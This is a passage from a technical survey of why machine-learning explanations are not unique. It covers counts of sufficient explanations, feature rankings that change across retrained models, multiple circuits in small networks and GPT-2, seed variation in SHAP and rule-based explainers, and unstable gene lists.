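| MNIST, 3s and 8s | 14,849,376 | 32 | 62 |
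| Lending loan | 459,258,918,095,775 | 3 | 157 |

If a feature has more than two values, a necessary reason does not specify which change would reverse the decision. In one of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a college rejects an applicant with a low SAT score and a medium grade average who failed both the essay and the interview. One necessary reason consists of the grade average and the essay. The college would have admitted the applicant if they had passed the essay and had a high grade average, but not if they had passed the essay and had a low average.

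A necessary reason can also be a single feature, such as the rich hometown of another applicant, Luna. She is admitted, but would have been rejected without it, whatever her other merits. Her hometown appears in all four of her sufficient reasons, so any search that returns a minimal sufficient explanation would reveal this bias. In Lisa's case, the bias appeared in only one of her two sufficient reasons, so a search could miss it.

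### Constraints between features

All these counts treat every combination of feature values as possible, including pixel patterns that nobody would write. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study what happens when some combinations cannot occur.

Suppose that in the four-feature model, every possible input with c and d also has a and b. Both {a,b} and {c,d} are still sufficient, but Cooper and Amgoud would discard {c,d} as redundant because it applies to only some of the inputs that {a,b} covers. This leaves one explanation instead of two.

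The second step, discarding the narrower explanations, is essential because excluding impossible inputs can by itself increase the number of explanations. For example, suppose a model has 21 features and its output copies the last one. When all features are present, that feature is the only minimal sufficient explanation. But if the last feature is present exactly when at least 10 of the other 20 are, any 10 of those 20 also guarantee the output, which adds 184,756 explanations. Cooper and Amgoud's method discards all of the added explanations, because the last feature covers every input that any of them covers.

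But constraints can also create explanations that tie on coverage. If a, b, c and d are always all present or all absent, each feature is sufficient by itself, so the number of explanations rises from two to four, and all four cover the same inputs. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest definition shortens the list by keeping one explanation from each such group, but the choice of which to keep is arbitrary.

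People often do not know the constraints and must rely on a sample of data. Cooper and Amgoud illustrate the risk with the same four-feature rule. In their sample of six inputs, a never appears without b, so {a} looks sufficient, but the model outputs no on an input with a alone. Explanations based on a sample are much faster to find, but they may be valid only for that sample.

### Why no ranking fits every retrained model

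The results so far concern a single fixed model. A separate theorem limits what one explanation can do for several retrained models that predict equally well. It concerns rankings of features by importance, such as those people make from SHAP values. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties that we might want a ranking to have:

- Faithful: it never places one feature above another if the model gives the second more importance.
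- Stable: it is the same for every near-optimal model.
- Complete: it orders every pair of features, without ties.

The theorem assumes that one near-optimal model gives feature j more importance than feature k, and a second gives k more importance than j. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking places either j above k or k above j. If it places j above k, stability requires the same order for the second model, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If it places k above j, it is not faithful to the first.

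A ranking can satisfy any two of faithfulness, stability and completeness. Each model's own ranking, with exact ties broken arbitrarily, is faithful and complete. Alphabetical order is stable and complete, and a ranking that ties j and k can be faithful and stable.

The last option, allowing ties, needs the weaker definition of faithfulness given above. Caraker and colleagues propose this solution, but their formal definition requires j to rank above k whenever the model gives j more importance. A tie violates that requirement, so the contradiction follows from faithfulness and stability alone.

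The assumption of opposite orders is easy to satisfy when two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping these two inputs to any model that relies more on j gives a model that has the same expected error but relies more on k. If training has no built-in preference between the features and never produces an exact tie, each order occurs half the time, so two independently trained models disagree with probability one half. Disagreement between training runs requires some randomness in training. When Caraker and colleagues turned off random subsampling in XGBoost, a popular program that builds models from many small decision trees, 50 seeds produced identical rankings, even though the alternative models still existed.

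Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the stated assumptions. Their project contains 305 theorems and lemmas, and translating the work into Lean exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions. The core theorem assumes only that near-optimal models rank features in opposite orders. Other results need up to 16 further axioms, some of which are rough idealizations. For example, the axioms imply that XGBoost gives the feature it picks first 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as another feature whose correlation with it is ρ, which is 5.26 times as much when ρ is 0.9. In trained models, the researchers measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, based on how often the trees split on each feature, so the axioms do not describe these models well even though the derivation is correct.

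### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, is to train M models with different seeds, compute each feature's average SHAP importance in each model, and take the mean over the models. Interchangeable features have the same expected importance, so their means converge as M grows. In any finite group of models the means will usually differ slightly, so a tie needs a rule. The paper uses

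Z = |mean difference in importance| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

and treats two features as tied if Z is below 1.96. A low value can mean that the features really are equally important, or that there are too few models to tell.

The number of models needed can be large. To reduce the chance of ordering two features wrongly to 5 percent, the paper gives the formula

M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

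where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumor cells, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped at a rate of 44.8 percent with single models, where 50 percent would be a coin toss, and still at 29.8 percent with averages over 25 models. By the formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

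An explanation averaged over many models describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but someone refused a loan wants to know why the lender's model refused it. In a simulation with 25 credit models, 43.2 percent of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender consulted. Averaging gives each applicant one stable reason, but that reason may not be the main one in the model the lender used.

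### What the survey of 77 datasets measured

Caraker and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, and called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were unstable. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

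The paper's introduction describes the 68 percent as cases where the most important feature changes. This overstates the result, because a single pair of features near the bottom of the ranking is enough to make a dataset unstable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs, which gives them more chances to count as unstable.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68 percent a conservative estimate, because 20 models are too few to detect many borderline pairs. But a pair for which only 5 percent of all possible models would disagree with the majority still crosses the threshold by chance 7.5 percent of the time. If there were 20 such pairs and they were independent, the probability that at least one would cross it would be 79 percent.

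Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In data from the lending platform Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.86, but their rankings were stable because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The survey measured rankings from retrained models, so the 68 percent does not estimate how often a repeated search on one fixed model returns a different explanation. The counting theorems do not estimate this either, because a search can return the same explanation every time even when a million exist.

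## Counting the good explanations of a single trained model

When two runs return different explanations, the cause may be the search or the model. Researchers can rule out the search by testing every candidate explanation of one trained model, but only if the model is tiny or there are few candidates. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks with as few as four hidden neurons. Even at that size, the typical network had dozens of explanations with a perfect score.

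### Every circuit in an XOR network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons and one output neuron, with 18 connections in total, so there are 262,144 possible sets of connections, or circuits. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. They called a circuit perfect if its circuit error was zero, and they found 85 perfect circuits.

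A circuit shows where a computation happens but not how it works. The researchers therefore tried to read each perfect circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as "and" and "or":

1. Start from the two inputs, which are already 0 or 1.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, list the activations it produces for every combination of values in the neurons that feed it.
3. Look for a cut-off that splits these activations into a 0 group and a 1 group, and note which logic gate the split matches. If several splits work, follow each one as a separate interpretation. If none works, abandon this interpretation.
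4. Repeat until the output neuron has a gate too.

The number of interpretations multiplies in step 3. In a second XOR network, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are. It computes "neither input is 1" if the cut-off is 0.321, and "the inputs are not both 1" if the cut-off is −0.003. Both interpretations fit its activations perfectly, and each leads to different interpretations of later neurons. One sparse circuit in this network had 24 interpretations. In one, the output neuron reverses one neuron in the layer below and ignores the other, while in another it combines the two.

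The 85 circuits in the main example had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1, check that they are not both 1, and combine the answers with "and". A mapping assigns each intermediate step to particular neurons. To test a mapping, the researchers ran the network on one input, recorded the values of those neurons, and inserted them while the network processed another input. They made the same swap in the algorithm and compared the two outputs. XOR has four possible inputs, so each step has 16 pairs to check, and in a perfect mapping the outputs match for all of them. The researchers found 159 perfect mappings for two candidate algorithms, with some for each.

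The balance was different in the second network, which had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Only 4 of the 56 formulas tested had a perfect mapping, and those 4 had 12 mappings in total.

Méloux and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the data and assumptions determine a single answer. They count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, most of the 45,702 explanations of the first network are incompatible with each other.

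The 85 perfect circuits may include many near-copies, because adding a connection that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Likewise, some of the interpretations differ only in how they describe a neuron that the output does not need. But the count leaves out every interpretation in which several neurons jointly represent one step. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the options to one in these experiments.

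### How size and training change the count

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one mapping. These medians are higher because they exclude networks in which the search found nothing valid. But the researchers skipped circuits that kept 70 percent or more of the network, so the circuit counts are lower bounds.

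Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. In networks with six hidden neurons, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates learned at once rose to four, then did not change significantly. The researchers had expected this drop because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for each. Large language models have far more neurons and far more tasks than these networks, so the two results lead to opposite predictions for them.

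Adding noise to the training inputs did not remove the problem. It cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. A perfect score therefore does not show that the network learned the proposed algorithm.

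To test a larger network, they trained one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST. They exhaustively searched its last layers, which form a small network with 21 connections, and found 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers argue that the full network must have either no valid circuit or at least 3,209, because any valid circuit in the first part can continue into any of those in the last. Under their definition, it has at least 3,209, since the whole first part counts as a circuit and reproduces itself exactly.

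However, this guarantees very little variety. The guaranteed circuits share all 117,120 connections in the first part and differ in at most 21 others, so their Jaccard overlap is above 0.999. The MNIST result shows that circuits are not unique in a larger network, but not that they differ substantially.

### Earlier searches on text and images

Researchers looked for multiple explanations among a model's inputs before anyone enumerated circuits. Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words in one beer review and called each group a sufficient input subset. Their algorithm masks features one by one, each time choosing the feature whose masking lowers the score least, until all are masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the score reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features form the first subset, and the algorithm repeats the process on the rest. One pass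 over a DNA sequence of 101 bases takes 5,151 model runs.

Carter and colleagues required the subsets to be disjoint, partly to keep their number manageable. As a result, the procedure finds only 2 of the 1,048,576 explanations in the formula with 20 pairs. The number of disjoint subsets still shows how many separate pieces of evidence the model could have used. For networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a DNA sequence, there was generally only one such subset. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) extends the method to larger images by using gradients to mask many pixels at a time. The resulting subsets are always sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

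In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) counted explanations for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches and blacked out all but a few. A set of visible patches counted as an explanation if it preserved at least 90 percent of the original confidence of the classifier, a VGG network, and no smaller part of the set did. There are about 563 trillion possible sets, too many to test, so they used a beam search guided by a heatmap of important regions.

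They reported an average of 1.87 explanations per image when no two could share a patch, and 4.51 when two could share one patch. The paper's headline figures round these to about two and about five. But in its breakdown, 79 percent of images had only one non-overlapping explanation, 15 percent had two, and 3 percent had three or four.

The averages do not fit this breakdown. Images with one to four explanations contribute only 1.19 to the average, so the remaining 3 percent would need about 23 non-overlapping explanations each to bring it up to 1.87. The reported variance of 1.01 rules that out. The figures for one shared patch have the same problem. The breakdown is probably more reliable than the averages, because a follow-up on 5,000 images produced a similar result. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that about 30 percent of images had more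 than one explanation when two explanations could share a patch, compared with 31 percent in the original breakdown.

Such counts depend heavily on how much the explanations are allowed to overlap. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applies the same grid and 90 percent rule to 13 networks and describes no limit on overlap. The average number of explanations per image ranged from 6.8 to 12.6 across the networks. Some networks had many small explanations and needed nearly every patch in each, much like the "or" of two pairs in the four-feature model. Others had larger explanations, and their confidence fell only gradually as patches were removed. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) also collects as many explanations per image as a beam search can find, but builds them from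 irregular image regions instead of a grid.

Shitole and colleagues wanted to know how many good explanations a trained model has because a single heatmap leaves out the alternatives. In their user study, people predicted the classifier's behaviour better when they saw several explanations together.

### What counts as good enough

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that this test is too loose because it checks the confidence in the original label but not whether that label still ranks first. They require the visible region, on its own, to get the same top label as the full image. Their program, MULTEX, can also use regions of any shape. The table shows their results for 3,923 ImageNet images and the ResNet50 network, counting only explanations that do not overlap.

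| Search and test | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shitole and colleagues: 90% of confidence | 70% | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| MULTEX: same top label and 90% of confidence | 52% | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| MULTEX: same top label only | 8% | 18% | 27% | 47% |

Dropping the 90 percent requirement raises the share of images with more than one explanation from 48 to 92 percent for the same network and images. The number of good explanations therefore depends on the test as well as the model. It also depends on the search method. MULTEX found more explanations than the older method despite applying a stricter test, probably because its regions were smaller (about 8 percent of the image, compared with 14 percent), so more of them fit without overlapping.

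The older method deteriorates quickly as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.01, only 2 percent of the regions it returned had the original label as their top label, so the network would have classified most of the extra "explanations" as something else.

A weak explanation can still reveal a fault. In one photograph that ResNet50 labels as a tennis racket, Chockler and colleagues found three separate regions, each enough on its own to produce that label. Two contain part of the racket, but the third shows part of the player's shorts, and the network is slightly more confident about it (0.25) than about the other two (around 0.23). A program that returned only one region could easily have returned part of the racket and missed the fault.

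### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, object more specifically that a circuit in these small networks is not the same kind of object as a circuit in a language model, where every component adds its output to a shared running total. They nevertheless found that circuits in GPT-2 are not unique either, since two circuits with an overlap of 4.1 percent both solved a name-prediction task perfectly. Makou and colleagues also conclude that circuits are not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though the circuits they found seemed functionally interchangeable.

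Exhaustive counts are possible in a language model if there are few candidates. Yavuz, for example, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. Alternatives were more common when the model had only weakly preferred the correct answer over the intermediate step before the intervention. Among the cases where overwriting all 12 neurons reversed this preference, two disjoint subsets could each reverse it in 13 of 15 cases with a weak initial preference, but in only 4 of 13 with a strong one. This makes sense because many small changes can flip the preference of a model that is already close to switching. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, and the strong cases involved partly different questions.

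There is less evidence about large models than the XOR counts might suggest. Nobody has enumerated the circuits of a language model, and the exact numbers from toy networks do not carry over. Still, a perfect score on these tests does not imply a unique explanation in a large model either.

### Accepting many explanations or demanding more

Méloux and colleagues describe two main responses. The first is to accept many explanations and judge each by its usefulness, for example in predicting or controlling the model. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This works only if the purpose is explicit. For example, the 85 XOR circuits all give the right answer when the inputs are 0 or 1 but may give different answers when an input is 0.5, so someone who needs predictions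 for such inputs has a reason to prefer some circuits.

The second response is to demand stricter causal tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states, and that anyone who leaves out a component should have to show that it has no causal role. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) distinguishes between image regions that are sufficient for a label, those that are necessary for it, and those that reproduce the original confidence exactly.

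Stricter tests can eliminate a whole family of explanations. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a small model ten questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. For each question, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of the 12 produced at least half of the full reduction. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any of these questions, so none of the subsets explains why the model answered Paris rather than another capital.

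But a stricter test does not always leave one short explanation. In the four-feature model, omitting either {a,b} or {c,d} would be unjustified, so only the complete reason, which includes both, would pass.

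## Experiments that repeat the same search with new random seeds

Listing every explanation of a large model is impossible, but it is easy to run an explanation tool twice on the same model and input, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the two explanations must then come from the tool's random choices.

### Rules read from a decision tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which explains one decision by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of that decision:

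1. Use a genetic algorithm to generate artificial inputs close to the real one. The model should decide half of them the same way as the real input and half differently.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce the model's decisions on these inputs.
3. Follow the real input through the tree. The conditions on its path form the rule.
4. Among the paths that lead to the opposite decision, pick those that require the fewest changes to the input. These are the counterfactual rules.

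In one example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000 and is refused. The rule given for the refusal is "age at most 25, no job and an amount above 5,000". One counterfactual rule is that a clerk with a car would get the loan.

The genetic algorithm optimizes the artificial inputs, not the rule, so the seed affects the rule only indirectly. The effect can still be large because a small change in the data can change a tree's first test and everything below it. In the four-feature model, "(a and b) or (c and d)", all four features are equally good first tests if every combination is equally common. A tree that starts with a or b gives the rule "a and b", and a tree that starts with c or d gives "c and d". A few extra artificial inputs of one kind can change which rule results.

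A later version, LORE-sa, generates several neighbourhoods (five by default), grows a tree on each and merges the trees into one. Its developers explained every test input five times and recorded the largest distance between any two of the five explanations. On average over their datasets and models, LORE-sa's explanations varied considerably less than LORE's. Their fidelity to the model's decisions in the neighbourhood was about the same. The rules covered more inputs but were somewhat less precise. An explanation took 316 seconds on average, compared with 285 for a variant that skipped the merging.

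SHAP varied even less in this test, but the developers attribute that to their filling in absent features from a single typical record, which removes most of the randomness.

Merging doesn't reveal alternatives, because an input still follows only one path through the merged tree. For the four-feature model, LORE-sa might return "a and b" more consistently than LORE does, but it would still not show "c and d".

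### Checking one run against another

Rules and counterfactuals from different runs can be checked against each other. Like sufficient and necessary reasons, a rule without exceptions and a change that reverses the decision must share at least one feature, as Geng and colleagues prove. Suppose one run of a rule search returns the rule that an insurer's model refuses everyone who smokes and has a blood pressure of at least 140. A counterfactual search with another seed then returns the result that Bob, who meets both conditions, would be accepted if he were ten years younger. The two results share no feature, so one of them must be wrong. Running the model once on Bob's data with the lower age shows which one.

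Two rules offer no such test, because they can have no features in common and both be correct.

Randomness in one search can also affect the result of another. If the counterfactual tool in Geng and colleagues' method returns a different exception on each run, the rule search may add different features and produce a different rule.

### Heat maps from four seeds

In *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020) reran a genetic search for explanations of images. Their method, EvEx, builds on LIME, which divides an image into regions, blacks some out at random, and fits a linear model that gives each region a weight. The weights form a heat map. The map depends heavily on how the image is divided, so EvEx searches for good values of the three settings that control the division.

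EvEx optimizes for three goals: the linear model should fit well, the most important region should have a high weight, and that region should be small. These goals conflict, so usually no candidate is best on all three. EvEx keeps the Pareto front, the candidates for which the search found no alternative that was better on one goal without being worse on another. It then averages their heat maps to produce the final explanation.

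The researchers chose eight tissue images in which a neural network had correctly detected cancer, and ran EvEx on each with four random seeds. The 32 Pareto fronts contained 15 to 61 candidates each, with an average of 37. For each pixel, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its weight across seeds by its mean weight. Where the mean weight was at least 0.5, this ratio never went much above 0.3. In one image, raising the cut-off to 0.8 lowered the maximum ratio from 0.295 to 0.073. Dividing by a larger mean explains part of that drop, but with an unchanged standard deviation the ratio would have fallen only to about 0.18. Pixels with weights near zero varied much more relative to their mean, which matters little for the explanation.

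The averages agree well across seeds, but each run had already found dozens of candidates that EvEx treats as equally good, and averaging removes the differences between them. In the four-feature model, averaging {a,b} and {c,d} gives every feature a weight of one half. That result would be the same for every seed, but it wouldn't show that a works with b and c with d. Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues point out that medical experts could also look at the members of a front separately. Because a run takes six to eight hours per image, few users are likely to repeat the search themselves.

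### Rerunning SHAP

Hwang and colleagues used two seeds to study disagreement between SHAP runs. The model seed controls training, and the explainer seed controls the background sample, the set of records from which SHAP takes values for absent features. In some tests they kept the trained model and changed the explainer seed. In others they retrained the model and kept the explainer's settings. Each test used five runs, which gives ten pairs of explanations per prediction. The background sample had 100 records, a common size in SHAP's tutorials. The tests covered four datasets and five types of model.

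The conclusion depends on how we measure disagreement. One common measure is the Euclidean distance between two lists of importance values:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences)

People who receive an explanation usually see the ranking of features, which can change even when the importances barely do. Suppose four features have importances of 0.100, 0.090, 0.051 and 0.049 in one run, and the last two swap values in the next. The Euclidean distance between the runs is only about 0.003, but the third most important feature has changed, so the Jaccard overlap of the two top-three lists is 0.5. If the first feature instead rises from 0.100 to 0.200, the distance is 0.1, about 35 times as large, but the ranking stays the same.

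Hwang and colleagues compared both measures with randomized baselines. For rankings, they scrambled a common order so that the probability of each result was proportional to q^k, where k is the number of feature pairs in the wrong order and q is between 0.3 and 0.5. For Euclidean distance, they divided a fixed total importance T at random among d features, with an expected share ρ going to r dominant features. The expected squared distance between two such divisions is

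2T² / (κ + 1) × (1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r))

where a higher κ makes the random divisions more alike. They set T to 0.4 and r to a third of the features, rounded down, and tried several values of ρ and κ. The lowest resulting baseline was the threshold.

Almost no pairs of runs exceeded the Euclidean distance threshold, but many pairs had different top-three lists. The table shows the results for one neural network, the FT-Transformer, when only the explainer seed changed.

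| Dataset | Pairs with different top-three lists | Pairs with a different top feature | Predictions whose top feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On the first two datasets, most changes affected the lower places in the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, two in three people would have seen a different main reason in at least one of the five runs. A newer method of choosing the background sample, designed to represent the data better, reduced that share only to 62 percent.

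The two measures give different results partly because of their thresholds. Replacing a single feature in the top three gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5, which is above the ranking baseline (about 0.30 for German Credit), so every change in the list counts. The Euclidean threshold is far more lenient. For ten features, as in Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a threshold of at least 0.125, while the average distance between a SHAP run and a reference computed from all the training data was 0.010 or less. A zero on this measure is therefore weak evidence of stability. The percentages in the table need no baseline because they only count changes.

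High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. For Alice, whose two runs had no top-three feature in common, the model's predicted probability of bad credit was 0.94. No feature was in her top three in more than three of the five runs, and her existing credit lines ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. But Alice is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

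### One exact answer or several

The differences between these SHAP runs are estimation error. To calculate SHAP values, we keep a subset of the applicant's features, take the rest from a background record, run the model, and average the output over all background records. We do this for every subset. A feature's SHAP value is the weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature joins a subset. This calculation has exactly one result once the model, the applicant and the background distribution are fixed.

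As expected, this error shrank with more computation. Diabetes has eight features, so SHAP could evaluate all 256 subsets. With all 313 training records as background, the disagreement between runs rounded to zero. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background sample from 100 to 1,600 records cut the share of pairs with different top-three lists from 49 to 19 percent. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which SHAP evaluated at most 1,024. Even with the full background, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still disagreed for the neural networks, because SHAP still chose the subsets at random.

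The exact values can still tie. In the four-feature model, all four features have a SHAP value of 0.25 if absent features count as 0. These values are uniquely determined, but any list of the top two is arbitrary, and estimation noise would change which pair ranks highest from run to run.

A search for the best set of features is different, because the tie between {a,b} and {c,d} remains however long the search runs, and neither set is an estimate of the other. Repeating the runs with a larger budget is therefore useful, as is recording the scores along with the explanations. If the scores keep improving, the earlier runs stopped too soon. If the scores level off at the same value and the explanations still differ, a tie is more likely, although all the runs may have missed a better set.

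### A model that gives the same rules after retraining

Some systems return much the same explanations even after retraining. *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduces SELOR, which changes a neural network so that it must choose a rule before it predicts. For the review "This place is awful. The pizza was cold, and the waiters were rude", the network picks the rule "awful, cold, rude". A second component estimates how often training reviews with all three words are negative, and the prediction depends only on that estimate. The rule is therefore part of the computation, although how the network chose it remains opaque.

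Lee and colleagues trained SELOR with five seeds on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. On average, explanations from different seeds shared 90.04 percent of their rule elements, and 71.27 percent of the explanations were identical. This is a harder test than rerunning an explainer, because the whole model changed each time.

Lee and colleagues attribute the agreement to the objective. SELOR scores a rule by how well it predicts the label across the whole training set. This score is a real number with the same meaning in every run, so two rules should rarely tie for best. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that designers can reduce instability by choosing an objective that gives different candidates different scores.

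But the experiment measured how often the winning rule changed, not how many rules scored almost as well. If "awful, cold, rude" predicts a negative review 98.1 percent of the time and "awful, rude, waiters" 98.0 percent, five similar networks may all select the first rule even though the second is almost as good. Lee and colleagues also accept that if several rules have exactly the same score, the network may find all of them, even though SELOR uses only one per prediction.

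Element overlap can be high even when the rule changes for more than a quarter of the reviews. For example, if each of four words in a rule independently had a 90 percent chance of reappearing, only about 66 percent of the rules would be identical.

### Choosing among programs that fit every example

When several explanations have a perfect score, we might train another model to pick the right one. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) tried this with computer programs. They used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each show a few example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote programs for the 120 evaluation puzzles, and an evolutionary search modified them. The researchers call a program an explanation if it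 produces the correct second grid for every example pair.

They found a program with a perfect score on the examples for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but no method that had to produce programs solved more than 68. So on at least 38 puzzles, such a program did not lead to the right answer. Taking the first program that fits is especially risky. With up to 16 model calls per puzzle, it lowered the average number of solved puzzles from 66.3 to 56.0.

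The researchers then trained a ranker on other ARC puzzles to recognize programs that would also work on the new grid. In testing, it had a 95 to 97% chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one (an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97). Using the ranker to choose among programs that the language model had written independently raised the number of solved puzzles by 4.4. It made no measurable difference for programs from the evolutionary search, where the number solved was 55.3 and 55.7 with two versions of the ranker and 55.5 without it.

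This is probably because the ranker relied on clues such as how many programs predict the same grid. Agreement between independently written programs is some evidence that they are right. But programs from one evolutionary search are often closely related, so they can agree because they inherited the same mistake. The same caution applies to counting votes among explanations from a single genetic search.

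Even a perfect ranker could have solved only 8 to 11 more puzzles than the simple selection rule, which solved 61 to 64. With 16 independent samples per puzzle, the language model wrote at least one program that fit all the examples on 102 to 106 puzzles, but it wrote one that was also correct on the new grid for only 71 or 72. The other unsolved puzzles needed programs that the model had not written.

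The same experiments show that reruns can understate how much results vary if they leave out a source of chance. When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues repeated one version of the search four times from the same initial programs, the standard deviation was 0.19 solved puzzles, compared with 2.24 when the language model wrote new initial programs each time. In another version, which also called the language model during the search, they fixed both the initial programs and the search seed. Eight runs still solved between 63.3 and 68.3 puzzles, because the provider's model did not always give the same response to the same request. Recording the seed is therefore not enough to reproduce a search that depends on a hosted language model.

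A puzzle solver has to choose a rule using only the worked examples, but someone explaining a classifier can usually run it on new inputs. One well-chosen input can show that a rule fit the earlier ones only by chance.

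## Stability selection and bootstrap feature selection

Statisticians check how much a search's result depends on the data by rerunning the search on altered versions of the sample. They developed this approach for feature selection, the task of finding the variables that help to predict an outcome, often a few dozen among thousands. Rerunning the search on the same sample with new seeds does not show this dependence, because every seed may find a feature that looks useful only because of a quirk in that sample.

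The bootstrap draws n records at random from a dataset of n, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some records therefore appear several times and others not at all, and a sample contains about 63 percent of the original records on average. Subsampling draws fewer records, usually half, without putting any back. With either method, a feature's selection frequency is the share of reruns that select it. Drawing half the records gives much the same frequencies as the bootstrap and is easier to analyze mathematically.

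### Seventy genes for breast cancer

In 2002, a research group published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumor predicted whether the cancer would spread within five years. The group had ranked thousands of genes by how strongly their activity correlated with the outcome in 78 patients, and kept the top 70. Other groups published their own lists, which had very few genes in common. The groups had studied different patients with different equipment, which might have explained the disagreement.

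Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed those differences by applying one method to one dataset. They took 96 patients from the original study and repeated the ranking on random groups of 77. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, but their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. With bootstrap samples of 77, the lists shared 12.2 genes, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.1. Two random lists from the 5,852 genes would share fewer than one on average. Part of the drop from 33.7 to 12.2 occurs because each bootstrap sample contains only about 53 different patients and so provides less information.

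The lists changed so much because many genes were almost equally good predictors of the outcome. At a false discovery rate of 10 percent, 1,234 genes correlated with it. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, the typical random error in a correlation was about 0.1, enough to move a gene hundreds of places in the ranking.

The different lists also predicted about equally well. Ein-Dor and colleagues built a classifier from each successive block of 70 genes in the ranking. Seven lower blocks, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, did as well as the top 70. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits into 77 training patients and 19 test patients. In more than 70 percent of the splits, at least one lower block matched the top block, and on average about four did. With 19 test patients, however, a modest difference in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

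Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients for two gene lists to share half their genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, combined eight datasets totaling 1,372 samples and found that the overlap between separately derived lists grew linearly with sample size, reaching 16.56 percent with 600 samples. If the overlap kept growing in proportion to sample size, it would reach 50 percent at about 1,800 samples, somewhat fewer than Ein-Dor and colleagues estimated.

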